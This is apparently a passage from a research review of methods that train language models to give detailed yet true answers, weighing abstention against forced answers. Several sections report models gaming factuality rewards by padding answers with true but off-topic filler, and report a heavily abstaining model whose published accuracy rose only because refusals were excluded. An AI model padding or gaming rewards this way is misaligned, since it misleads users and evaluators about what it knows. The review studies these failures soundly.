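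Most of the models in the experiment didn't train on these amounts, however. Cohen and colleagues used the reward directly, with PPO, only for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. For the larger models they used DPO, a method that needs less compute. It learns from pairs of answers and uses the reward only to decide which answer in a pair is better. Any reward that ranked the answers in the same order would have produced the same pairs, so these models didn't necessarily learn the reward's 0.85 threshold. On the small model, the two methods gave similar results.

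### What the models trained on

A stage called structure tuning came before the preference training. The model first answered each training question. If its answer was true but not the most specific, the model trained on a true answer one level more specific. If its answer was true and already the most specific, the researchers skipped the question. If its answer was wrong, the model trained on "I don't know".

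This stage gives the model the more specific answer whether or not it had already stored that answer. It also teaches the model to abstain, before the reward has any effect.

Only 1,000 of the 3,000 training questions had nested answers, such as Blackwood, Caerphilly County Borough, Wales and the United Kingdom for a baseball player's birthplace. The other 2,000 asked for lists, so for most of the training, a more informative answer meant a more complete list. For a question about which cities have Voice Media Group newspapers, the lowest level named one city and the highest named all five.

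The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, as percentages. GRANOLA-EQ is Yona and colleagues' set of questions with true answers at several levels of detail.

| Version | GRANOLA-EQ accuracy | GRANOLA-EQ informativeness | TriviaQA precision | TriviaQA correct-answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 61.1 | 53.4 | 53.5 | 53.5 |
| Prompt only | 71.2 | 56.8 | 64.2 | 46.1 |
| Eight examples in the prompt | 63.1 | 58.5 | 65.3 | 46.1 |
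| Fine-tuned on the finest answers | 71.5 | 58.0 | 54.7 | 54.7 |
| Structure tuning only | 64.8 | 57.4 | 57.1 | 49.9 |
| Preference training only | 64.5 | 61.1 | 59.5 | 49.1 |
| Both stages | 74.8 | 64.2 | 70.1 | 47.2 |

### Abstention, better examples or the reward

The rise in TriviaQA precision comes from abstention. Dividing the correct-answer rate by precision shows that the fully trained model attempted about 67% of the questions. Its wrong answers fell from 46.5% of all questions to about 20%, and its right answers fell by 6.3 points. If it gained no new right answers, about one in five of the answers it stopped giving had been right, compared with more than half of its answers overall, so it had learned to abstain mostly where it would have been wrong.

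The share of questions answered correctly fell on all five question sets that Cohen and colleagues used to test factual accuracy. On Natural Questions, precision rose from 28.9% to 61.7%, but the model answered only about a third of the questions, and the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 28.9% to 21.5%.

Prompting alone achieved much of this. Instructing the model to give the most informative answer it could, and not to answer if it didn't know, produced about two-thirds of the gain in TriviaQA precision and about three-quarters of the gain in GRANOLA-EQ accuracy. But it produced less than a third of the gain in informativeness, where training made the most difference.

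Fine-tuning on the most specific answers, without a reward or training to abstain, also raised accuracy on GRANOLA-EQ by 10.4 points, but it raised precision on TriviaQA by only 1.2 points. A third of the training questions came from GRANOLA-EQ, so the model may have learned what answers to such questions usually look like, which would help less on trivia from other sources.

The reward's own effect shows most clearly in the model that had preference training without structure tuning. Its accuracy rose by 3.4 points and its informativeness by 7.7. The average credit for each correct answer, which is informativeness divided by accuracy, rose from 0.87 to 0.95, so its correct answers became more specific. The model that had both structure tuning and preference training gave more correct answers than the original, but its average credit was 0.86, so by this measure they were no more specific.

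The calculation is rough because Cohen and colleagues don't explain how they counted abstentions on GRANOLA-EQ. They report an informativeness of 52.4 and an accuracy of 52.1 for the small model trained with PPO. Informativeness can't exceed accuracy if both scores cover the same questions, since a correct answer earns at most full credit.

The list questions offer better evidence that pressure can bring out stored facts. On one set, QAMPARI, the share of correct items that the model named rose from 8.9% to 17.4%, while precision barely changed (22.4% to 22.7%). The model could evidently name many more true items than it usually did. But more than three-quarters of the items it named were false both before and after, so the number of false items must also have roughly doubled.

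This gain did not require the reward. On QAMPARI, eight examples in the prompt raised the share of items named to 13.9%. On the other list dataset, fine-tuning on the most specific answers scored the same as the full method.

Cohen and colleagues' training made the model more informative and cut its false answers on TriviaQA by more than half, but on every factual test the model also answered fewer questions correctly. These results support a narrower claim than their conclusion that training for informativeness improves factuality and that the two don't trade off against each other. The results also don't show that rewarding detail caused the drop in errors. Showing that would require a comparison run that gave every true answer the same reward and kept everything else unchanged. Gao and colleagues' penalty for wrong answers raised precision without any extra reward for detail.

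The pressure for detail also sometimes backfired. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 of the trained model's mistakes and found that the original model had also been wrong on 84% of those questions. For another 13%, the trained model's answer was much longer than the original's. They suspect it had learned to treat length as a sign of informativeness.

### Counting the true claims in a long answer

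In a biography or an explanation, a model can add detail by making more claims as well as by making each claim finer. That gives a reward something easy to count. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used such a count to train Llama 3.1 8B to reason before it writes a long answer. A larger model splits each answer into separate claims, a search engine looks for evidence on each one, and the larger model judges whether the evidence supports it. If F of an answer's T claims have support, the reward is:

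F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

The first term is close to precision. Rewarding precision alone would favour a single safe claim over fifty claims with one mistake. The "+ 1" slightly offsets this, because one true claim on its own scores 0.5 while fifty out of fifty score 0.98. The middle term rewards detail directly, and the last keeps the answer relevant. The constants λ and μ weight those two terms.

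This reward also has a break-even point. With λ at zero, adding a claim raises the average reward if the claim's chance of being supported is greater than F/(T + 1), which is roughly the precision of the answer so far. The original model averaged 23.5 supported and 22.1 unsupported claims, which puts the threshold at 50%. The trained model's averages put it at 71%. Setting λ to 0.1 lowers the two thresholds to about 42% and 63%. The threshold rises as the model improves, whereas InFact's point values stay fixed.

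Chen and colleagues tried several settings and averaged the results over six sets of questions. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
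| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The main model was trained for precision and relevance, without the detail term. It made half as many unsupported claims as the original model and 23% more supported ones. Not all of that came from the reward, because the model had already trained on the most precise of its own sampled answers. That earlier training raised precision to 55.9% but cut supported claims to 17.5. The reward then raised both, so in this experiment the model became more accurate and more detailed at once.

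Raising the detail term to 0.1 added about 15 supported and 6 unsupported claims to each answer. The extra claims were about as accurate as the rest, which seems to support the view that pressure toward specific answers surfaces knowledge the model already holds.

However, GPT-4o, the judge, gave these longer answers lower ratings, and the model with the highest precision got the lowest. Chen and colleagues found that this model had padded its answers with true but general statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model was asked who Leon Wildes is. Its answer described him as an immigration attorney, included a statement that details of his work weren't readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law, each of which the reward counted. These facts are widely repeated in training text, so stating them is no evidence that the model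 has recalled something rare about him.

One way to discourage padding is to fix in advance which facts count. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards a model for stating facts from a checklist of verified knowledge that it already had before this training. The reward has separate terms for accuracy on the checklist and for the truth of anything beyond it.

### Five methods on the same model

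*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) independently tested this method and four others by training Llama 3.1 8B with each one and scoring the results in the same way. Apart from two narrow exceptions, no method did significantly better than the original model.

One exception was a method whose answers had shrunk to about one word. The other was Chen and colleagues' method, which did slightly better on biographies when off-topic claims were excluded. With those claims included, its precision was 34.2%, compared with 35.1% for the original model, and it made fewer supported claims (10.1 instead of 12.0).

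This doesn't refute the original result, because Amatya and colleagues ran only 11% as many training steps and adjusted a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. They had predicted that such a short run would gain far less.

*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed results with the same kind of reward. The reward barely changed Llama 3.1 8B's precision (62.9% to 63.0%) but raised a score based on the number of supported claims from 67.7 to 80.6. It improved Qwen3-8B's precision by only 0.1 points and slightly lowered its supported-claims score.

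Amatya and colleagues also counted "filler", their term for true claims that don't address the question. For every method that wrote full-length answers, 178 to 223 of the 490 biographies, or about two-fifths, contained at least one such claim. When asked about a garden designer called Diego Suarez, their version of Chen and colleagues' model wrote that it didn't recognise him and then described what garden designers do. The answer scored 0.93 out of 1 for factual precision. The run that produced it left out the relevance term, but that term is worth at most 0.1, which is too little for an honest attempt with several mistakes to score as high.

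A model can get more reward by adding filler, but this study doesn't show that training with the reward produced more filler. Filtering out off-topic claims removed 12% of the original model's supported claims on biographies and 11% of the trained model's. On more general questions, it removed 20% and 25%. The two-fifths figure is probably also too high. Two of the researchers checked 300 claims by hand, and where they agreed, they confirmed only 55% of the automatic filter's "irrelevant" labels.

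In the same check, the researchers agreed with 97% of the automatic checker's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections, so a model trained against it would lose reward for some true details. The choice of evidence mattered more than the choice of method. Checking biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web lowered precision by about 20 points and moved Chen and colleagues' method from slightly below the original model to significantly above it.

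The retrained model was much more willing than the original to answer short questions. Out of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, it got 52 right, compared with 34 for the original, but its wrong answers rose from about 154 to 534. This change came from the supervised stage before the reward was introduced, since the model already had almost the same results after that stage.

A method called KnowRL shows the opposite problem. It gives a reward of 2 for a right answer, 1 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering is worthwhile only when the model is more than two-thirds sure. On 500 SimpleQA questions, the released KnowRL model refused 93%, while the model before training refused 10%. Right answers fell from nine to two, but the published accuracy measure rose from 2.0% to 5.7% because it leaves out refusals. InFact's precision on trivia rose for the same reason, though it lost a much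 smaller share of its right answers.

### Trimming detail the model doubts

The other way to balance detail and truth is to let the model write a full answer and then cut back the parts it is unsure of. Google's 2023 launch demonstration of its chatbot Bard included the false claim that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, point out that saying only that the telescope had taken such pictures would have been true and informative.

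Their method, selective abstraction, makes this kind of edit automatically. The model writes an answer, splits it into single claims and states its confidence in each. For every claim below a chosen confidence threshold, it writes a series of vaguer versions, ending with no claim at all, and states its confidence in those too. The method keeps the most specific version that passes the threshold, and the model then combines the remaining claims into a new answer.

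Because vaguer claims are safer anyway, Goren and colleagues compare methods that keep the same amount of information. Like Ellinger and Groh, they measure information by how far a claim narrows down the possibilities:

information = 1 − log(number of people who fit the claim) / log(number of all people)

Wikidata lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" fits fewer people, so it scores 0.39, compared with 0.28 for "born in England". If a model is sure of England but not of London, changing the claim to "born in England" keeps about 70% of its information, whereas deleting it keeps none.

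Across five models, making doubtful claims vaguer worked better than deleting them. Goren and colleagues plotted the share of false claims against the information kept and measured the area under the curve, so a smaller area means fewer errors for the same information. On biographies, the area was 20.7% smaller on average than with deletion, and 35.6% smaller for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. On questions covering 38 subjects, it was 13.2% smaller on average. Human and model judges generally preferred the edited answers to the originals.

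Prompting a model to match its detail to its confidence was less effective. At the same level of information, error rates were 12.0 points higher on biographies and 9.6 points higher on the other questions. A version of DRAG, Yona and colleagues' method of combining several sampled answers, did even worse.

Like any method that matches detail to confidence, selective abstraction leaves errors unchanged when the model is confident in them. It was also only slightly better than having the model rewrite each doubtful claim freely, without the ordered series of vaguer versions. Its area was 7% to 8% smaller on average.

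Luo and colleagues trained models to soften or drop unreliable claims themselves, using a method called calibration-aware generation. They took a model's reasoning, checked the claims in each step with a search engine and labelled the step reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrote the final answer to rely only on the reliable steps, softening or dropping the rest. They trained the model on both the labelled reasoning and the rewritten answer, so that it would learn to label its own steps without search. Ellinger and Groh's training on short answers had a similar aim, but they chose the target answers by agreement among samples, without checking them.

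For Qwen3-8B, precision rose from 60.2% to 70.8% and the score for supported claims fell from 79.4 to 73.1. Across three Qwen models, a fuller version of the training, in which the two smaller models also learned from a stronger one, made answers 56% to 63% shorter. The modest fall in the supported-claims score may understate how much true detail the answers lost, because an answer earns full marks once it reaches a typical number of supported claims for its subject, and losing claims beyond that number does not lower the score.

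Llama 3.1 8B's precision rose from 62.9% to 70.4%, and its score for supported claims rose from 67.7 to 79.0. Trimming alone can't add true claims, so the training must have changed what Llama wrote in the first place. The reward modelled on Chen and colleagues' had raised the score for supported claims about as much but hadn't improved precision.

Training models to refuse whole questions did far worse, cutting Qwen3-8B's combined score from 65.6 to 30.2. Part of the drop comes from the scoring, which gives a refusal zero for both precision and detail, but a refusal also loses every true claim the model could have made.

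The labels seem to control what the model states in its final answer. When Luo and colleagues changed "unreliable" labels to "reliable" in the reasoning, the final answers grew longer, and the reverse change made them shorter. The reasoning itself shrank by only 3% to 13% after training, so most of the cutting happened between the reasoning and the answer. A developer could therefore press a model for as much detail as it can produce while it reasons, and check only the final answer for truth.

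## Demanding specific answers without checking that they are true

Checking answers requires reference data or a search engine, but developers often push models for specific answers without using either. They fine-tune a model on detailed answers that someone else wrote, reward whichever answers a judge prefers, or write prompts that rule out "I don't know".

### Training on facts a model has not stored

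Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to answer "Where is Benedict located?" with "Hubbard County". The answer is true, but if the model hasn't stored that fact, it may learn to name a county whenever a question calls for one, with no basis for its choice.

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a mid-sized version of PaLM 2. The researchers asked the model each question 170 times, using ten different sets of examples in the prompt. The model never gave the right answer to 36% of the questions, including the one about Benedict, and the researchers called these facts unknown. The model may still have stored some of them, since probes later found facts in other models that those models never produced in 1,000 tries.

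They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets of facts and tested it on other questions. The table shows its accuracy, as a percentage, at the best point to stop training (usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data) and after 50 passes. The last two columns cover only test facts that the model had always recalled before fine-tuning.

| Facts used for training | All questions, best point | All questions, 50 passes | Well-known facts, best point | Well-known facts, 50 passes |
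|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always recalled | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Sometimes recalled | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Recalled only in random samples | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and most of the harm came only once it had learned them. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a simple formula to sets that mixed the two:

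accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K and U are the known and unknown examples the model has learned, each as a share of the training set. Learning an unknown fact therefore lowers accuracy slightly more than learning a known one raises it. The same pattern appeared, less than half as strongly, on kinds of questions the training hadn't covered, so learning where unfamiliar places are could cause errors about who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned to give unsupported answers in general.

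Training worked best on facts the model recalled only sometimes. It raised accuracy on similar test facts to 69.9%, compared with 60.1% after training on facts the model always recalled. So fine-tuning on exact answers can bring out stored facts, as the surfacing view predicts, if the developer chooses facts the model already recalls some of the time.

### Guessing or forgetting

A habit of guessing doesn't obviously explain why the model lost so many facts it had always recalled. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) propose that learning new facts damages similar old ones. They invented places, assigned each to a real country and fine-tuned a small Qwen model on these invented facts. Some places had plausible names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), while others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

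If fine-tuning mainly taught the model to answer without support, both kinds of name should reduce accuracy on real places equally. The table shows how far that accuracy fell from its peak after the model learned 10,000 invented facts. Similarity compares the model's hidden states for the invented names with those for real cities, and a value of 1 means they point in the same direction.

| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy (points) |
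|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Name-like, with two pieces randomised | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Name-like, with one piece randomised | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

With a million invented facts, name-like places cost 39 points and random identifiers no more than 4. Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the model as a memory in which similar names share storage. Teaching it that Bergadena is in Greece also changes its answer for Milan:

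push toward "Greece" for Milan ≈ learning rate × strength of the correction × similarity of Bergadena and Milan

This is good evidence of interference, but it doesn't rule out learned guessing. A model could learn to make up countries for strings that look like codes and still answer normally about Milan. The experiment also measured damage to facts the model had reliably recalled, whereas a habit of guessing should show up most on questions it can't answer. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier evidence of such a habit, in which fine-tuned models answer unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers paired with unfamiliar questions in their training data.

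Developers can avoid much of the forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues added a penalty that grew as the model's output probabilities moved away from those of an earlier copy. On real facts, this cut the loss of accuracy from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned new facts almost as well. When they fine-tuned the model on Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and answers, its accuracy on known facts ended 2.6 points below where it had started and 7.4 points below the best that any version reached. With the penalty, it ended 3.1 points above where it had started.

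### Rewards that favour fuller answers

A reward can favour detail even if nobody designed it to. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) trained Meta's Llama 2 70B first on answers written by people and then on preferences between its own answers. The preferences came from a version of the same model, which rated how well each answer followed the instruction and tended to score longer, more detailed answers higher. The table shows the average number of correct and wrong claims per answer before and after the preference training.

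| Questions | Correct / wrong before | Correct / wrong after | Correct share of the net increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 21.1 / 26.8 | 24.6 / 35.0 | 30% |
| Factual requests from a general test | 16.7 / 29.0 | 22.9 / 34.6 | 53% |
| Knowledge questions from several sources | 21.2 / 25.8 | 28.1 / 26.8 | 87% |

On biographies, the preference training added more than twice as many wrong claims as correct ones. Lin and colleagues conclude that this kind of reward encourages models to make things up. But nearly all of the net increase in claims on their last set of questions was correct, which doesn't fit that conclusion well. Perhaps answers to those questions could include more widely known facts, some of which may have been padding, whereas a biography needs details about one person.

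In a smaller experiment, Lin and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to prefer details that were true but came from outside the model. Before this training, the model wrote biographies with 14.4 correct claims and 22.0 wrong ones on its own, and 18.6 correct and 15.9 wrong when given retrieved documents. They then trained it to prefer the document-based biographies to its own. Without documents, the trained model made 12.7 correct claims and 34.9 wrong ones. It had apparently learned to imitate the style of the document-based biographies without learning the facts in them.

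When the model wrote both the preferred and rejected biographies from memory, and a fact checker chose between them, its biographies averaged 15.4 correct claims and 20.7 wrong ones. Lin and colleagues applied the same idea to the larger model by training it on its own answers to factual requests and adding preferences based on fact checks. Its biographies then averaged 25.9 correct claims and 28.5 wrong ones, better on both counts than with the unchecked reward, and it followed instructions about as well.

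Later models still tend to answer when a question is unclear. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba on questions such as where fighting happened in the First World War, which could call for a continent, a front or a single battle. When asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous, most of the models identified the ambiguous ones more than half the time. But when asked to answer the questions, they typically did so more than 95% of the time instead of asking for clarification. Su and Cardie attribute this to training that rewards answers that look helpful, though they didn't compare models trained with and without such rewards.

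### Reasoning models that make up more facts

Rewarding correct final answers can also leave some facts unchecked. In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) compared six ordinary models with related reasoning models and found that the reasoning models gave more false answers. DeepSeek-V3 answered 53.0% of TruthfulQA questions truthfully, compared with 45.2% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. On HaluEval-QA, which asks a model to tell correct answers from false ones, V3 scored 70.6% and R1 scored 51.8%.

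They offer three theoretical reasons for the increase. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, and right answers have probability p, the training signal is usually zero and occasionally large. Its variance, divided by the square of its average, is:

(1 − p) / p

That is 1 when p is 50%, but 99 when p is 1%, so training on hard questions is erratic. The model must also keep trying varied answers to find a right one, and varied answers include more false ones. Finally, a model that always gives the same wrong answer never earns a reward, so it gets no signal to change. The first and last of these problems better explain why training might fail to remove errors than why it would add them.

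The comparison has problems. Four of the six reasoning models learned by imitating text from DeepSeek-R1, without reinforcement learning, so their errors can't come directly from a reward. Their errors may be more like those of Gekhman and colleagues' model, which also learned to copy answers it had no basis for. Some scores are also too low to reflect ignorance alone. One of these models scored 11.6% on HaluEval-QA, where guessing should give about 50%, so it must often have misread the task or replied in the wrong form. And OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did better than GPT-4o on all three of Li and Ng's tests.

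Even if outcome rewards do increase false answers, that would not contradict the gains in recall that Yang and colleagues found. Their reward checked facts, whereas a reward for solving mathematics problems does not check a model's beliefs about history or geography. The studies also count different things, and a model that stops abstaining can give more right answers as well as more wrong ones, as Gao and colleagues' Qwen model did. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found the same tension in reasoning models, whose reasoning improved the accuracy of their answers but made them worse at recognising when they should not answer.

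Li and Ng's remedy was to check each sentence of the model's reasoning against evidence such as Wikipedia text. A sentence scored 1 if the evidence supported it and -1 if the evidence contradicted it, and they added the average score to the reward for the final answer. They also reversed the training signal for false sentences in successful attempts and true sentences in failed ones. With this training, the scores of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters rose from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA and from 65.2% to 89.5% on grade-school mathematics. The model also did better than a version trained on the same questions with a reward for the final answer alone.

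### Forcing an answer after "I don't know"

The cleanest way to test whether pressure brings out knowledge is to forbid abstention in the prompt, because this doesn't change the model. Researchers can let a model abstain, then require it to answer the questions it declined.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) reports a test close to this, using 1,000 SimpleQA questions converted to multiple choice. GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly when it had to choose one of four options. When it could also abstain, it answered 30.0% correctly and 13.4% incorrectly, and abstained on the other 56.6%.

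These totals give a rough idea of how accurate the model's forced answers were on the questions it later declined. At least 36% of them must have been right, even if the model's forced answers were all correct on the questions it later chose to answer. If it was right on the same questions in both rounds, about 60% were right, not far below the 69% for questions it chose to answer.

Guessing among four options would be right 25% of the time, but the options weren't equally plausible. In one example, "Golden Gate" appears among the possible winners of an engineering award. If the model could always rule out two options, guessing would be right 50% of the time, and most of its success could be luck. The prompt also encouraged needless caution by warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

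In another experiment, Kumaran and colleagues changed the model's confidence directly. They took the difference between Gemma 3 27B's hidden states on questions where it was confident and questions where it wasn't, then added or subtracted that difference while the model answered. Between the two extremes, abstentions fell from 66.5% to 7.0%, and accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. The questions again had four options, and about half of the additional answers were therefore right.

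Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three commercial models true-or-false logic problems with "unknown" as a third option. The models chose "unknown" 34.5% of the time. When the researchers reran those problems without that option, the models answered 66.1% of them correctly. After the correction for guessing, this suggests the models could solve about 32% of the problems they had declined.

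Replacing "unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "triangular" had almost the same effect, so some abstentions were a response to the extra option rather than to doubt. But these problems include all the necessary facts, so they test reasoning rather than recall. "Unknown" can also be the right answer to a logic problem, so choosing it is different from admitting ignorance.

Open questions, which offer no answer options, give much lower figures. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026), Qwen3-8B was right on 53.8% of the questions it chose to answer and on 10.9% of those it first declined and was then required to answer. It had search results, so this result doesn't measure recall alone either.

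Gekhman and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments allow an indirect estimate of how often a model is right on closed-book questions it could have declined. They trained one version of PaLM 2 on true answers, half of them to unknown questions. It answered every test question and got 43.0% right. Another version, trained to say "I don't know" to the unknown questions, answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. If, among the questions the second version answered, both versions got the same ones right, then the first was right on about 16% of the questions the second declined.

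| Test | Model | Forced answers that were right | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false logic problems | Three commercial models | 66% | 50% |
| Closed-book, four options | GPT-4o | About 60% | 25% to 50% |
| Closed-book, open answer | PaLM 2, two fine-tuned versions | About 16% | Not measured |
| Open answer with search results | Qwen3-8B | 11% | Not measured |
| Closed-book, open answer | Llama 3 8B | Under 8% | Not measured |

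The last row comes from the experiment in which Tao and colleagues blocked the word "unsure". Models seem to decline to answer mostly when they know least. *No Answer Needed* (2025) used probes to predict from a question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. The probes gave even lower scores to questions that models answered with "I don't know" than to those they got wrong.

No experiment seems to have settled how many forced closed-book answers come from stored facts. A good one could use paired prompts like those in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026), one requiring a short answer and the other allowing "I don't know". Researchers would first test which facts the model had encoded, for example with Calderon and colleagues' article completions. They would then force answers to the questions the model declined and grade them at several levels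 of detail. To estimate chance, they could count how often the model's answer to one question also fit another question of the same kind. If forcing brings out stored facts, forced answers should be correct more often for encoded facts than for facts the model hadn't encoded, and more often than chance.

### When forced answers are worth having

The best reply from the surfacing view is that abstention also has a cost. Suppose a model declines 100 questions and, when forced, answers 25 correctly and 75 wrongly. Abstaining would have lost those 25 right answers. If a right answer is worth 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer costs c, forcing changes the score by:

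25 − 75c

| Cost of a wrong answer | Change in score |
|---|---|
| 0 | +25 |
| 0.1 | +17.5 |
| 1/3 | 0 |
| 1 | −50 |
| 9 | −650 |

Forcing an answer is a gain only if a wrong answer does less than a third as much harm as a right answer does good. That might be true in a pub quiz but not for the dose of a drug. In general, the break-even ratio of harm to good is the number of right answers gained divided by the number of wrong ones added. This ratio was about 1 when Kumaran and colleagues raised Gemma's confidence on multiple-choice questions. On SimpleQA, the retrained Llama model that Amatya and colleagues tested gained 18 right answers and about 380 wrong ones, a ratio of only about 0.05.

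The calculation changes if the user can check the answers. A historian looking for 100 birthplaces could look up each suggestion in a parish register. If each check subtracts k points and the checks catch every error, the result is 25 − 100k, which is a gain as long as k is less than a quarter of the value of a right answer.

Even an imperfect way of sorting the answers can help. Suppose the samples agree well on 40 of 100 questions, where 20 forced answers are right, and poorly on the other 60, where only 5 are. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 0.5, forcing all 100 answers loses 12.5 points, but forcing only the first 40 gains 10.

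The user may also not need the exact answer. If 45 of the 75 wrong cities are at least in the right country, naming only the country would give 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones. Even if a correct country earns only half credit, this scores 35 − 30c, which is higher than the 25 − 75c from naming cities, whatever the penalty c for a wrong answer.

The 25 right answers may be most useful in training, because a reward for correct answers has nothing to strengthen if the model abstains on all 100 questions. A developer could therefore forbid abstention while collecting answers for training, reward only the correct ones, and later teach the model to abstain.
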